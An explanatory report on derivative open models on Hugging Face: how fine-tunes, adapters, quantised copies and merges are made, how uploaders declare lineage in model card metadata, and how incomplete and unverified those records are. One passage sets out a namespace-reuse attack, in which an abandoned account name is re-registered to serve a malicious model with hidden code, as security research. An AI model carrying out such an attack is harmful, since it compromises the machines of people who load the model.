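# Model lineage and inherited documentation on open model hubs

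## What is a derivative open model, and what is a model card for?

A derivative model is an AI model made from an existing one by training it further, compressing it, adding parts to it or merging it with another model. Derivatives are usually made from open models, because anyone can download a copy and alter it. A model card is a document that a model's maker publishes alongside it to describe how it was made, what it is for and how it performed in tests. This report covers the two together because a derivative starts as a copy of someone else's files but is a new model with its own behaviour.

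### Weights, open weights and hubs

A neural network turns an input into an output through many multiplications and additions that use a long list of numbers called weights. To train the network, a program feeds it examples, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this many times. The model consists of the trained weights and the architecture, which specifies the number of layers and how the numbers combine. The "27B" in the name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B refers to its roughly 27 billion weights. At the usual 16 bits each, they take up about 54 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop's disk.

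The OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* defines an open-weight model as one whose developer lets others download the trained weights and run them on their own machines. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source also asks for the recipe for the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with it. People who download a model usually get the weights without the means to work out how they were produced. Developers cannot recall weights after release, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, and users can get round the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning.

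People share these files through model hubs, websites where each model has its own page, or repository, holding the weights and the card. Hugging Face, an American company, runs by far the best-known hub. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of the site's download history, calls it the primary global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models. This figure counts repositories, so a compressed copy adds as much to it as an original does. AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025) estimates that the first million took more than 1,000 days from March 2022, when tracking began, and the second million took 335 days.

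### Four ways to make a derivative

The model directly above a derivative is its parent. The root model is the one at the top of the family, trained from scratch. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* distinguishes four relations between a derivative and its parent, which differ a good deal in what happens to the weights.

A **fine-tune** is a parent model trained further on new data, such as a general language model given extra training on medical questions. The architecture and the number of weights stay the same, but the values of the weights change, typically all of them and each by a little. These small changes can still alter the model's behaviour a lot.

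An **adapter** leaves the parent's weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. In the most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the maker takes a table of weights *W* in the parent and trains two thin tables, *B* and *A*, whose product has the same shape as *W*. When the model runs, it uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The adapter file is therefore small, but it works only when the user loads it together with its parent. The maker can also add *BA* into *W* and upload the sum as a complete model, which then looks like any other fine-tune.

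A **quantised model** is a copy that stores each weight at lower precision. The maker picks a step size for each small block of weights and rounds every weight to the nearest step. With a step of 0.05, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.15, and the file stores only the whole number 3 for that weight. At four bits per weight, Qwen3.8-27B shrinks from 54 gigabytes to about 14. The architecture is unchanged, and every weight stays close to its original value. The maker doesn't intend to change the model's behaviour, but the rounding errors add up across billions of weights.

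A **merge** combines the weights of two or more parents. In the simplest version, the maker averages them position by position, so a weight of 0.2 in one parent and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.4. The parents must share an architecture for the positions to line up, and in practice averaging works best when they also share a root model. A merge needs no training data. One example in Hugging Face's documentation combines InfinityRP-v1-7B and mistral-7b-v0.1-layla-v4. No training run produced the resulting combination of weights, so neither parent's test results were measured on it.

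Makers also apply several of these steps in sequence. One trending model on Hugging Face in late October was a version of Qwen3.8-27B uploaded by DavidAU, with 1.73 million downloads. Its very long name includes the words "Fusion", "Uncensored" and "GGUF". GGUF is a file format that people mostly use for quantised models. "Uncensored" normally means that someone has suppressed the model's tendency to refuse requests, and "Fusion" may refer to a merge. The name alone doesn't show how many steps lie between Alibaba's original and this file, or in what order they were done.

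People in the field use "base model" for both a parent model and a root model. Hugging Face's model cards have a base_model field where an uploader can name the parent. The documentation's example is zephyr-7b-beta, which can be a parent but is not a root, because it is itself a fine-tune of Mistral 7B.

### One family: Granite 3.1

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the documented links between 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One small family in the map consists of IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and its 146 derivatives, many of them by outside developers.

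Eighteen of Granite's derivatives were made directly from the root model. Thirteen of these are quantised copies, none of which has any recorded derivatives of its own. The other five are fine-tunes, and three of them have no recorded derivatives either. The 128 models further down the tree, nearly nine in ten of all Granite's derivatives, descend from the remaining two fine-tunes, one of which has far more descendants than the other. The whole tree spans five generations.

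The shape of the family tree matters to anyone relying on documents about the root model. A flaw introduced in one of those two fine-tunes could reach a large part of the family, and tests of the root could not have caught it. The quantised copies' lack of descendants seems to be typical. Laufer and colleagues found that adapters and quantised models are far less likely than fine-tunes to have descendants, and they excluded both when they studied how traits pass down the generations.

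They also left out merges, for a different reason. The Granite family contains no merges, so it is strictly a tree. Every model except the root has exactly one parent, and the links upward from any model form a single chain that ends at IBM. If a hobbyist averaged two fine-tunes from different branches, the new model would have two parents. Its ancestry would split into two paths that rejoin higher up, because both branches descend from Granite, and a tree cannot contain that pattern.

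The links between models form a looser structure than a tree, called a directed acyclic graph. "Directed" means that each link runs one way, from parent to derivative. "Acyclic" means that following the links forward never leads back to the starting point, since a parent has to exist before anyone can build on it. The whole graph is still called a "model tree". Merges were considerably rarer than the other kinds of derivative in the 2025 data, so most families, or most parts of them, still look like trees.

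Granite's family is also tiny by current standards. Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, which Constellation Research quotes, counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 180 to 210 new ones per day over the first seven months of the year. By the end of November there were more than 170,000, according to the Chinese news report *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (凤凰网, 2026). In the summer count, Google was second to Alibaba, and Meta had fewer than half as many derivatives as Qwen. The third-largest source was Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised and ready-to-fine-tune builds of other developers' models. Many people therefore appear to start from a copy already one step removed from the original.

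### The model card

The model card predates nearly all of these models. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with every model they release. At the time, the documentation of commercial systems, where it existed, gave little idea of where a system would fail. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had to try commercial face recognition to learn that it could not detect her face. She and her collaborators went on to show that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

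Their card has nine sections:

- **Model details**: the developer, date, version, type of model, training method, licence and a contact address.
- **Intended use**: the purposes and users the developer had in mind, and the uses that are out of scope.
- **Factors**: whatever performance may vary with, such as groups of people, the camera or the lighting.
- **Metrics**: which measures of performance the developer chose, and why.
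- **Evaluation data**: the datasets behind the test results.
- **Training data**: the same for what the model learned from, as far as the developer can disclose it.
- **Quantitative analyses**: the results, broken down by each factor and by combinations of factors.
- **Ethical considerations**: sensitive data, possible harms and what the developer did about them.
- **Caveats and recommendations**: anything left over, including further tests that somebody ought to run.

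The quantitative analyses are the part of a model card most specific to one set of weights. Mitchell and colleagues illustrated this with a sample card for a classifier that scores how toxic a comment is, built by Jigsaw for its Perspective API. They tested two versions on artificial sentences containing different identity terms. Version 1 did badly on several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". Version 5, released after the developers had worked on the bias, performed much more evenly. Although the versions shared a name and purpose, a reader who judged version 5 by version 1's results would have been badly misinformed, and judging version 1 by version 5's results would have been a worse mistake. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that developers should update the card with each new release.

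Their other sample card is for a model that detects smiles in photographs and is itself a fine-tune. The card describes the model as pretrained for face recognition and then fine-tuned to classify smiling, but does not name the parent. The nine sections include no prompt for a parent model. The closest is the "model version" entry, where a developer explains how a model differs from its own earlier versions. In tests, when the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that more fine-tuning, for instance on pictures of older men, might reduce this gap. Doing so would create a derivative for which the card's charts were no longer accurate.

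"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. The paper says that cards are unlikely, at least in the near term, to be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones. It therefore treats them as one tool among several, including third-party audits.

Hugging Face adopted the idea and cites the 2018 proposal in its documentation. On its hub, a model card is a text file, README.md, with structured metadata at the top and free text below. The card should describe the model, its uses and limitations, how its maker trained it and on which datasets, and its evaluation results.

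### What a derivative's record has to contain

A model's lineage is the chain of parents from the model back to its root, or several chains if there are merges. Provenance, which people often use to mean the same thing, is the model's whole origin and history, including the data, the code and the people as well as the lineage. Either can be well documented when the other is not. A quantised copy of Granite that links correctly to IBM's model has a complete lineage, one step long, but its users may still know little about the text that IBM trained on. The smile detector's card lists the makers, the year and the dataset, which covers much of its provenance, but its lineage can be traced back only to an unnamed face recognition model. The AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of a model's components, sources and licences, is an attempt to record provenance in this wider sense.

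A derivative on a hub needs a true record of its parent and a description of itself. Hugging Face leaves both to the uploader or the uploader's software, and both may be missing. About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues collected had no card. An uploader who names the parent and copies its card preserves the lineage but publishes test results for a different model. If the uploader instead writes a careful new card but doesn't name the parent, users won't know that a fault later found in the parent concerns them.

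A derivative's page is often the only one users see. In late October, a new model called flint, from the developer RecursiveSI, had about 14,000 downloads on Hugging Face, while Unsloth's quantised copy had 178,000. Download counts are a crude measure, but a gap that wide suggests most people running flint got it from Unsloth, with whatever documentation Unsloth provided.

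## How does a model hub record which model came from which?

A hub can link a quantised copy, such as Unsloth's, to the original model only if the copy's repository names the original. On Hugging Face, this information is usually a line or two in the model card's metadata, which the hub uses to build the model's family tree.

### From the card to the model tree

The metadata block sits between two lines of three hyphens and is written in YAML, a plain text format that pairs each field's name with a value. Hugging Face uses the block for search filters and details on the model page, such as the licence and training datasets. The base_model field records lineage by giving the parent's identifier on the hub, which consists of the owner's name, a slash and the model's name. The base_model_relation field gives the kind of derivative, and its four documented values are finetune, adapter, quantized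 and merge.

Someone who fine-tuned zephyr-7b-beta on medical questions could write this:

```yaml
---
license: mit
base_model: HuggingFaceH4/zephyr-7b-beta
base_model_relation: finetune
---
```

For an adapter trained on the same parent, the block might be:

```yaml
---
library_name: peft
base_model: HuggingFaceH4/zephyr-7b-beta
base_model_relation: adapter
---
```

The library_name entry identifies the software that loads the model, here PEFT, Hugging Face's library for training adapters. A merge has several parents, so base_model becomes a list. This block uses the two parents from the documentation's example:

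```yaml
---
base_model:
- Endevor/InfinityRP-v1-7B
- l3utterfly/mistral-7b-v0.1-layla-v4
base_model_relation: merge
---
```

A quantised copy has one parent and the relation "quantized". Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* advises makers to put such copies in a separate repository, link them to the original in this way and document any difference in performance.

If an uploader leaves out `base_model_relation`, the hub infers it. Hugging Face's model card documentation doesn't explain how, but discussions on model pages suggest that file formats matter. In *Update `base_model_relation` to `finetune`*, Aarsen, a Hugging Face employee, stated the relation explicitly to correct a fine-tune's listing. The hub had listed it as a quantised model because its repository contained ONNX files. ONNX is a format for running a model in different software, and people often use it for compressed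 models. In *Base_model showing up as finetune*, bartowski reported the opposite mistake, a quantised copy listed as a fine-tune. bartowski suspected the cause was that the weights were in safetensors, a format common among uncompressed models. Either format can hold weights at full or reduced precision, so the format is weak evidence of how a model was made.

The hub then turns the fields into tags. A quantised copy of MiniMax-M2.5, for example, has the tag "base_model:MiniMaxAI/MiniMax-M2.5" and a second tag with "quantized" inserted before the parent's name. Users can filter by these tags to find every model that names a given parent. The parent's own card doesn't list its derivatives, so the list on its page depends on the derivatives' cards.

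The model page displays the result as a model tree, with the parent above and the derivatives below, sorted by relation. Since each card normally names only the step directly above, the hub has to assemble a longer lineage from several cards, often written by different people. Snider and Virgil describe one such chain for their Lemma models in *docs* (2026). It starts with Google's Gemma 4, followed by a copy under the account LetheanNetwork, a modified version under the account lthn, and quantised versions of that modified version. If the card of the LetheanNetwork copy lost its base_model entry, the hub could no longer trace the quantised versions back to Google, even though their own cards were correct.

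The same data now affects which models people see when they browse. In May 2026 the hub added a "Base only" switch that hides all fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantised models, and a filter that shows just one of these types, according to Hugging Face's *Filter Models page by Base Models only* (2026). A fine-tune with no base_model entry would presumably be listed as a base model, unless the hub can recognise it another way.

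### Who fills in the fields

Uploaders can enter metadata through a form on the website, by editing the YAML by hand or from a Python program. The release checklist includes base_model "if applicable", so uploaders decide whether to fill it in. The checklist also offers instructions that let a coding agent handle the upload, the card and the metadata, so some uploaders may never look at the field.

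Software wrote many of these entries even before coding agents. PEFT has a function that creates or updates the card when someone saves an adapter. According to Hugging Face's documentation, it adds the library's name and version, information about the parent and details of any quantisation. PEFT is well placed to record the parent because it has to load it to train the adapter. But it only has the address from which the program loaded the parent, which may be a folder on the user's own machine. In one reported bug, PEFT wrote the path of a temporary folder into base_model, even if the user had supplied a proper name. The upload failed because the hub checks the form of the entry and rejected the path as an invalid identifier.

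Mergekit, a popular tool for combining models, provides similar help for merges. The card-writing code by Goddard (2024) classifies each model in the merge recipe as a hub repository or a local folder. A path that starts with a slash or a tilde, or contains more than one slash, counts as local. If any other name matches no folder on the maker's computer, the code treats it as a hub repository without checking the hub. The code puts the hub names in the base_model list, while local models appear only in the text of the card.

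If a hobbyist merges a downloaded model with a private fine-tune, the metadata will name only the downloaded parent, and if all the merged models are local, the list of parents will be empty. *Upload README.md with huggingface_hub* contains a card with an empty list, for a model called cohere_acegpt_selfmerged_8. The metadata labels the model as a merge but gives its parents as "[]", so its name is a better clue to its ancestry.

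Other automatically written cards have no base_model entry. For example, in January 2026 a user uploaded a retrained version of BERT, an older language model from Google. The training software filled in the library name and a tag marking the card as automatically generated, but left out the parent model.

Hugging Face staff have tried to fill such gaps by opening pull requests, which are proposed edits that a repository's owner can accept or reject. In August 2024, when the model tree was new, davanstrien opened *Add base_model metadata* and told the uploader that the edit would place the model in the tree. The uploader thanked davanstrien and accepted. In another request, *Add base model metadata*, davanstrien instead said that the edit would help users understand the model's lineage. After julien-c, in *[metadata] Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, suggested the field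 to bartowski, who publishes quantised copies, bartowski added it by hand and promised to include it in future cards.

A bot called librarian-bot also does some of this work. It is part of Librarian Bots, which Hugging Face describes as its machine learning librarian's effort to improve documentation on the hub. For merges, the bot reads the recipe file that mergekit saves, finds the parents and proposes the missing base_model entry in a pull request (*Librarian Bot*). The bot's stated reason is that the entry will make the model easier to discover and show the influence of the models behind it. This works only if the maker uploaded the recipe and the owner accepts the edit. Owners can also disable pull requests altogether, according to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*. Hugging Face's *Base model explorer* puts the share of models with a base_model entry at 38%, but that count is undated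 and probably old.

### Declared, not verified

The record of a model's parent is a statement by the uploader, which the hub formats and displays. No step in the documented process compares the derivative's weights with those of the named parent, and the parent's developer doesn't have to confirm the link.

In *remove base_model*, a Hugging Face employee, victor, found a model that listed itself as its own parent, which broke the tree. Software could catch a loop like that without opening the weights, so it is a little surprising that a person had to. A plausible but wrong parent is much harder to notice, because the page looks the same as it would if the entry were true.

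Errors in the relation field can also persist until someone has a reason to correct them. Snider and Virgil had labelled one of their modified Gemma models as quantised, although they considered their changes to its weights a fine-tune. They corrected the label because they believed that the hub uses these fields to rank search results as well as to draw the tree. If they are right, uploaders have a reason to keep the fields accurate, but also a reason to falsely name a popular model as the parent.

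The hub may not restrict the relation field to the four documented values. In a March 2025 snapshot of the hub's metadata that accompanies *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025), the base_model_relation column holds 11 distinct values. Some could be spelling variants or combinations of the documented four, but software that expects only those four would still have to handle the others.

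### Several relations in one field

The four labels also don't fit every case. Snider and Virgil call the LetheanNetwork copy of Gemma a "namespace fork", which seems to mean the same model under another account, but they list it as a fine-tune. No documented label describes an unmodified copy, so whoever makes one has to choose a label that implies a change or let the hub assign one.

A single relation can describe only one step in making a model, but some models go through several. DavidAU's version of Qwen3.8-27B, for example, may be the product of a merge, further changes and quantisation. The maker could record every step by uploading each intermediate model to its own repository and linking them in order, but few hobbyists have much reason to do that. Because base_model takes hub identifiers, a parent that was never uploaded to the hub cannot appear in the chain.

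Merge lists also omit how much each parent contributed and in what role, so the tree can show only that each repository contributed something. Many merging methods treat one parent as a reference point, calculate how each of the others differs from it, and add a mixture of those differences back to it. In one recent merge of four small language models, the reference model is the second name in the base_model list, and readers have to check the card's text to learn its role. Goddard's code also puts any adapters used in the merge in the same list as the full models.

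### A repository is not a version

A parent model can change after someone has built on it. Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository* explains that every repository on the hub uses Git, a system for tracking changes to files. Git saves each state of the repository as a commit with its own identifier, which code can use to load a particular version of a model. The documented base_model field takes only the repository's name, so it doesn't record which version of the parent was used.

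Suppose a developer uploads a model in May, someone fine-tunes it in June, and the developer replaces the weights in July. The fine-tune's base_model entry still links to the right repository, but the current weights there are not the ones used for the fine-tune, and the card may include new test results. A visitor could guess which commit was the parent by comparing the dates in both histories, but the guess could be wrong because whoever made the fine-tune might have used an older download.

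Developers who publish an update in a new repository can use the hub's new_version field to link to it from the old model's page. If there have been several updates, the link leads to the latest. Using a new repository preserves the old version, so its derivatives still point to the model they were derived from. The field doesn't help when a developer overwrites the weights in the same repository.

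In 2024 mofosyne, in *Model Card*, asked Hugging Face to allow structured entries in base_model, to hold more detail about each parent. The maintainers declined because changing the format would have broken outside tools and much of the hub's own software. One maintainer suggested a separate custom field and offered built-in support if a standard emerged. A separate field is a sensible way to protect existing software, but nothing an uploader writes in it will affect the tree until the hub supports it.

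### When a parent is renamed, hidden or deleted

The base_model field identifies the parent by name, so a correct entry can become wrong even if the derivative doesn't change. The mildest case is a renamed parent. According to documentation cited in a July 2026 forum thread, *How to change your username*, Hugging Face redirects visitors from the old address to the new one and keeps the download count and likes. The thread's main respondent found no equivalent promise for renaming a whole organisation, which changes the identifiers of all its models. The respondent also recalled a case from 2022 in which an old name still worked in a browser but not in the Transformers library's usual loading command. Hugging Face fixed a related fault that August, so this may no longer happen, but a redirect that works in a browser may still fail in other tools.

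If the owner makes the parent model private, it disappears from other users' searches and its address returns a "404 - Repo not found" error. A deleted model also returns a 404, so someone who follows a base_model entry to such a page can't read the parent's card or tell from the error whether the parent still exists.

When a parent model is no longer available, its fine-tunes, merges and quantised versions still work, but a new user can't run an adapter without finding a copy of the parent elsewhere. According to the same forum thread, a parent is better protected if its repository has a DOI, the permanent identifier common in academic publishing, because the owner then normally needs Hugging Face's help to rename, delete or hide it.

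In the worst case, someone else takes over the account name a model was published under. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when a user or organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the account name. In their invented example, a company called DentalAI publishes a model called toothfAIry and later deletes its account. A stranger then registers the name and uploads a malicious model as DentalAI/toothfAIry, and every program that loads the model by name gets the stranger's version.

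In that scenario, the name returns an error for a time, and users may notice. If another company instead buys DentalAI, moves the model to its own account and then deletes the old account, a redirect keeps old programs running without an error until the stranger registers the name. The new repository then takes priority over the redirect. This behaviour can also be useful to a legitimate owner. In *How to prevent automatic redirection of repo url?*, patrickramos had renamed a repository and created a new one under the old name, but the browser kept going to the renamed repository. A reply attributed this to the browser's cache and announced a change to stop it.

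Saraf and Balassiano, who work for the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. On each service they found models whose original owners' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model with hidden code. When they deployed the model, the code gave them access to the machine running it. They also found thousands of vulnerable projects on GitHub. Google now scans for abandoned models every day and blocks their deployment, but in September 2025 the researchers considered the underlying problem unsolved.

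The researchers' experiments were about loading models, but they also found reusable names in model cards. A base_model entry with an abandoned name would have the same weakness. If a stranger recreated the parent's repository, the derivative's card would point to an unrelated model, and a declaration that was true when written would become false. The researchers advise developers to load a fixed commit instead of the latest version under a name, but a base_model entry can't specify a commit.

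### Other hubs

OpenCSG, another hub for open models, records lineage in much the same way. Its *Model Cards* describes a README file with a YAML section at the top, and its *Model Tree* sorts derivatives into fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantised models. The links between models come mainly from the README's metadata. OpenCSG calls this method accurate and flexible. It is flexible, but its accuracy depends on what uploaders write.

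Unlike Hugging Face, OpenCSG uses "base model" only for the root of the tree. This definition is easier to picture but works poorly for merges, since a merge of models from two families has no single root.

Some catalogues mainly pass on models from Hugging Face rather than host their own community of uploaders. Saraf and Balassiano found thousands of these models on Kaggle, Google's data science site, and some had names that a stranger could register on Hugging Face. Even if users of such a catalogue never visit Hugging Face, which model they get can depend on who owns a name there.

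## How much of the family tree is recorded?

Two teams have mapped the family trees of all public models on Hugging Face by downloading every model's metadata and linking each model to the parent its uploader named. In the earlier map, five in six models have no link to any other model, and the metadata can't show how many of them have a parent their uploader didn't name.

### Two maps of the declared links

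Laufer and colleagues made the larger map. They collected the metadata of all 1.86 million models on the hub and requested each model's card. They took the links between models from the base_model tags and did not examine the weights. Families in this map can be narrower than a single release. For example, Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B are two sizes of the same Alibaba release, but they belong to separate families because Alibaba published each as a base model.

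The map contains 191,072 fine-tuning links, about one for every ten models. Only 40,922 of these fine-tunes (21%) have a recorded grandparent, and only 10,965 (6%) have a recorded great-grandparent. These counts cover only fine-tuning steps, so if someone fine-tunes one of Unsloth's quantised copies, the chain stops at the copy.

Most of the links also belong to a few very large families. The fine-tunes form 119.8 million pairs of siblings (models with the same parent), or about 1,250 siblings for the average fine-tune. The large families raise this average because a parent with 500 fine-tunes contributes 124,750 pairs, while a parent with two contributes one. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, had the most direct derivatives.

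Laufer and colleagues described the shape of whole families with a measure called structural virality, the average number of links between two members of a family. When everyone builds directly on the root, any two derivatives are two links apart, so the average stays near 2 however large the family grows. It rises when people keep building on each other's models. Many families had low averages, but some models were nearly 40 generations deep. The researchers counted only the first parent listed for each merge, a rather arbitrary choice because the order of the list may not reflect how much each parent contributed.

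The earlier map dates from July 2024, shortly before the hub introduced its model tree. In *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain*, Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2025) collected 760,460 models and found that 117,245 of them (15.4%) had a parent listed. About 95% of those had exactly one listed parent, and the most for any model was 53. Only 13,985 models had any recorded derivatives. DistilBERT, a small language model, had the most, with 5,240.

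The researchers had to interpret many of the entries before they could draw the map. In 16,477 entries, the uploader had left out the owner's name and written only a model name, such as "roberta-base". Facebook's model and 39 others had that name, and the researchers assumed that uploaders meant the most popular one. They could not find a matching model for another 2,501 entries. Uploaders had listed 675 models as their own parents, and one uploader had entered the same parent 64 times.

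Stalnaker and colleagues also followed 53,151 chains from a root to a model with no derivatives. The average chain had 6.2 models, the median had 4 and the longest had 40. These chains look much deeper than the later map, in which four in five fine-tunes have no recorded grandparent. Part of the difference is that they counted chains, and merges multiply chains. If two models are each a merge of two roots, merging them produces a model at the end of four separate chains. I would not rely on the average in any case.

 

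At least 102,591 models in the graph have a parent but no derivatives. Each should end at least one chain, so the 53,151 chains must leave out many of these models.

Very long chains don't necessarily involve many owners. In one chain, 39 of the models belonged to the owner of the last one, who had presumably uploaded successive rounds of training as separate models. But in about four chains out of five, the owner of the last model owned none of the others, so any documentation it inherited came from other people.

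### How many parents go unnamed

Uploaders can also name a parent in the text of the card, where a map built from metadata would miss it. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, looked for cards on more than 800,000 models. About 36% of the models had no card. The researchers used a language model, Llama 3, to check the other 510,000 or so cards, and about 35% of those contained nothing useful about the source model. In total, about 60% of the models had either no card or an uninformative one.

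That left about 330,000 models, but many of their cards named only the root. The researchers read 500 randomly chosen cards themselves and estimated that fewer than half of the 330,000 named the true parent. That is at most 165,000 models, or about one in five overall. The estimate is rough because they had no independent record of the true parents to check against.

The result is close to the 15.4% that Stalnaker and colleagues found in the metadata in the same year. The hub has roughly quadrupled in size since then, so both figures are old. Hugging Face's undated figure of 38% is probably more recent, because it is so much higher. Some of those entries will name the root instead of the parent, so the share with a correct parent is lower than 38%.

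Some models have no parent, so none of these percentages is the share of derivatives whose parent is unrecorded. More than 5,600 of the models in the July 2024 data were called ppo-LunarLander-v2. These are small programs that learn to land a simulated spacecraft, and people normally train them from scratch as an exercise. An empty base_model field is correct for such a model, but it looks the same as one that the maker of a fine-tune forgot to fill in.

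A fairer test starts with models known to be derivatives. Stalnaker and colleagues came close to this when they examined 187 of the most downloaded and most liked models by hand. Eight were quantised copies, which must have a parent, but the parent was missing from the metadata of all eight. This shows that even popular models could lack a recorded parent. Eight models are too few to give a rate, however, and some prolific uploaders of quantised copies, such as bartowski, have filled in the field since then.

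*Economies of Open Intelligence* used human annotators on a larger sample. The researchers took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks between June 2020 and August 2025, a total of 2,875 models that accounted for about half of all downloads. Four trained annotators consulted each model's card and, where necessary, its paper and code. They counted a model as a derivative if its maker had started from another model's weights, but not if it only used the same architecture or code.

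In this sample, 21% of downloads went to models made by supervised fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples), 16% to models made by continued pretraining (further training on general data), and 4% to quantised models. Derivatives therefore received roughly two-fifths of downloads. The study reports that models with two or more rounds of derivation received 7%, although its own breakdown of second rounds adds up to more than that.

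In the sample of 187 popular models, by contrast, only four named a parent in the metadata. The comparison is loose, because one figure is based on downloads and the other on models, but it suggests that many well-known derivatives were missing from the declared tree. Hand annotation can fill such gaps for only a small number of models. The 2,875 hand-annotated models were about 0.15% of the hub, and the annotators still depended on what the makers had published.

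### What a missing generation does to the statistics

Naming the root model instead of the parent in the base_model field distorts the tree differently from leaving the field empty, because it makes more distant descendants look like direct derivatives of the root. Suppose that model A is fine-tuned from a root model R, and four other people then fine-tune A. If all four name R as the base model, perhaps because users will recognise it, their models are recorded as R's children when they are its grandchildren.

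| | True tree | Recorded tree |
|---|---|---|
| Direct derivatives of R | 2 | 6 |
| Direct derivatives of A | 4 | 0 |
| Generations below R | 2 | 1 |
| Links where the language changes | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Sibling pairs with the same language | 6 of 7 | 10 of 15 |

R still has six descendants in total, so this kind of error doesn't change the recorded size of a root's whole family. But A appears to have no descendants, although most of the family descends from it, so anyone who found a flaw in A would see no derivatives to check.

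The recorded tree also exaggerates how much models change from one generation to the next. The switch to German happened once, when someone made A, but the recorded tree shows it on five links. Models in the true tree match their parents about as often as they match their siblings, while those in the recorded tree match their siblings far more often than their parents.

Laufer and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real data. On average, two sibling fine-tunes had more similar metadata than a fine-tune and its parent. They attribute this to makers' tendency to change models in the same direction, for example by narrowing a multilingual model to English. That may well account for most of the effect, but skipped generations would push the result the same way, and the declared links alone can't separate the two causes.

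An empty field splits families instead. If the four makers correctly name A but A's own maker names no parent, R appears to have one derivative, and A appears to be a root with four. There are then too many roots, and the families are too small and too shallow. The July 2024 map contained 643,653 separate groups of models, 98.8% of which had only one model. An unknown number of these would join larger families if their uploaders filled in the field.

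Researchers can't correct for missing links by multiplying the recorded ones by a constant, because the gaps are unlikely to be random. Tools such as PEFT and mergekit record the parent model when they can, so the recorded tree probably includes a larger share of adapters and merges than of fine-tunes made with someone's own training script. The gaps also affect what the tree can show about documentation. Laufer and colleagues found that almost every model with a recorded relative had a model card, while models without recorded relatives often had none. This is close to inevitable, because the card is where a model's parent is declared. Averages for derivatives therefore cover only those whose makers, or their software, wrote at least part of a card.

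### Datasets and teacher models

A complete tree of weights would still leave out the data that shaped each model. Nearly every model on the hub learned from a dataset, but in July 2024 only 9.9% had one listed in their metadata. Among the 187 popular models the share was 30%. Many of the listed names are also of little use. Stalnaker and colleagues could not match 34,159 of the entries to a public dataset on the hub. In Laufer and colleagues' later data, the most common entry was "imagefolder", which is a general tool for loading a folder of pictures, not a dataset.

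*Economies of Open Intelligence* looked beyond the metadata and found more disclosure, but also a steep decline in it. In 2022, 79% of downloads went to models whose training data was both named and publicly available. By 2025 the share was below 40%. For a derivative, the study considered only the data added in the latest step. A fine-tune on a public dataset could therefore count as fully disclosed even if the root model's training data was secret, so the share of models whose data users can trace back to the root must be lower.

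Other models also shape a model through its training data. A developer may have a stronger model write example answers, discard poor examples or grade the new model's attempts during training. A model is often called a teacher when another model learns from its outputs. The new model doesn't contain the teacher's weights, and none of the hub's four relations describes the link. Stalnaker and colleagues found 1,416 cases in which an uploader had listed a model in the dataset field. Some of these may be mistakes, but others could be attempts to record a teacher in the only field that seemed to fit.

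Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, traced such links for four unusually well-documented releases: Olmo 3 and DR Tulu from the Allen Institute for AI, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. They built a system, ModSleuth, on top of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. ModSleuth collects a release's official papers, cards and code, extracts every mention of a model or dataset, and works out which version each mention refers to. It then records how each model or dataset contributed, with the supporting passage, and repeats the process for those it has found.

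The system found 1,060 dependencies that a separate check by another Claude model confirmed from the cited evidence. A wider count, which adds links found while investigating other releases, comes to 1,654:

| Type of dependency | Number |
|---|---|
| Datasets used in training | 813 |
| Operations on training data, such as generating or filtering it | 350 |
| Links between weights, as in a model tree | 28 |
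| Influences outside training, such as evaluations and borrowed methods | 463 |

A model tree can show fewer than 2% of these dependencies. Some of the others run through chains of up to eight links. SmolLM3, for example, was trained partly on FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. FineMath's makers selected the pages with a classifier trained on ratings from Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. SmolLM3's card doesn't mention Llama, so a reader would have to go from that card to FineMath's and then to the classifier's to find the connection.

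In other cases the evidence was in code. DR Tulu's main paper attributes its generated training data to OpenAI's models, but an appendix mentions data from a tool called ScholarQA, whose code uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. Olmo 3's training scripts show that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B graded the model's answers to questions without a checkable solution. Adhikesaven and colleagues report that some of the dependencies they found were unknown even to the models' developers.

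The true number of dependencies is probably higher. The system can find only what developers have published, and the researchers had no complete list to check its results against. They tried to make one by hand, but after many hours on a single model, their list was still far from complete. They also warn against comparing models by these counts, because a model will appear to have few dependencies if its developer discloses little. The same search would find almost nothing for a typical hobbyist's fine-tune with a short, automatically written card, whatever the maker had used.

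## Can missing or false lineage be recovered from the models themselves?

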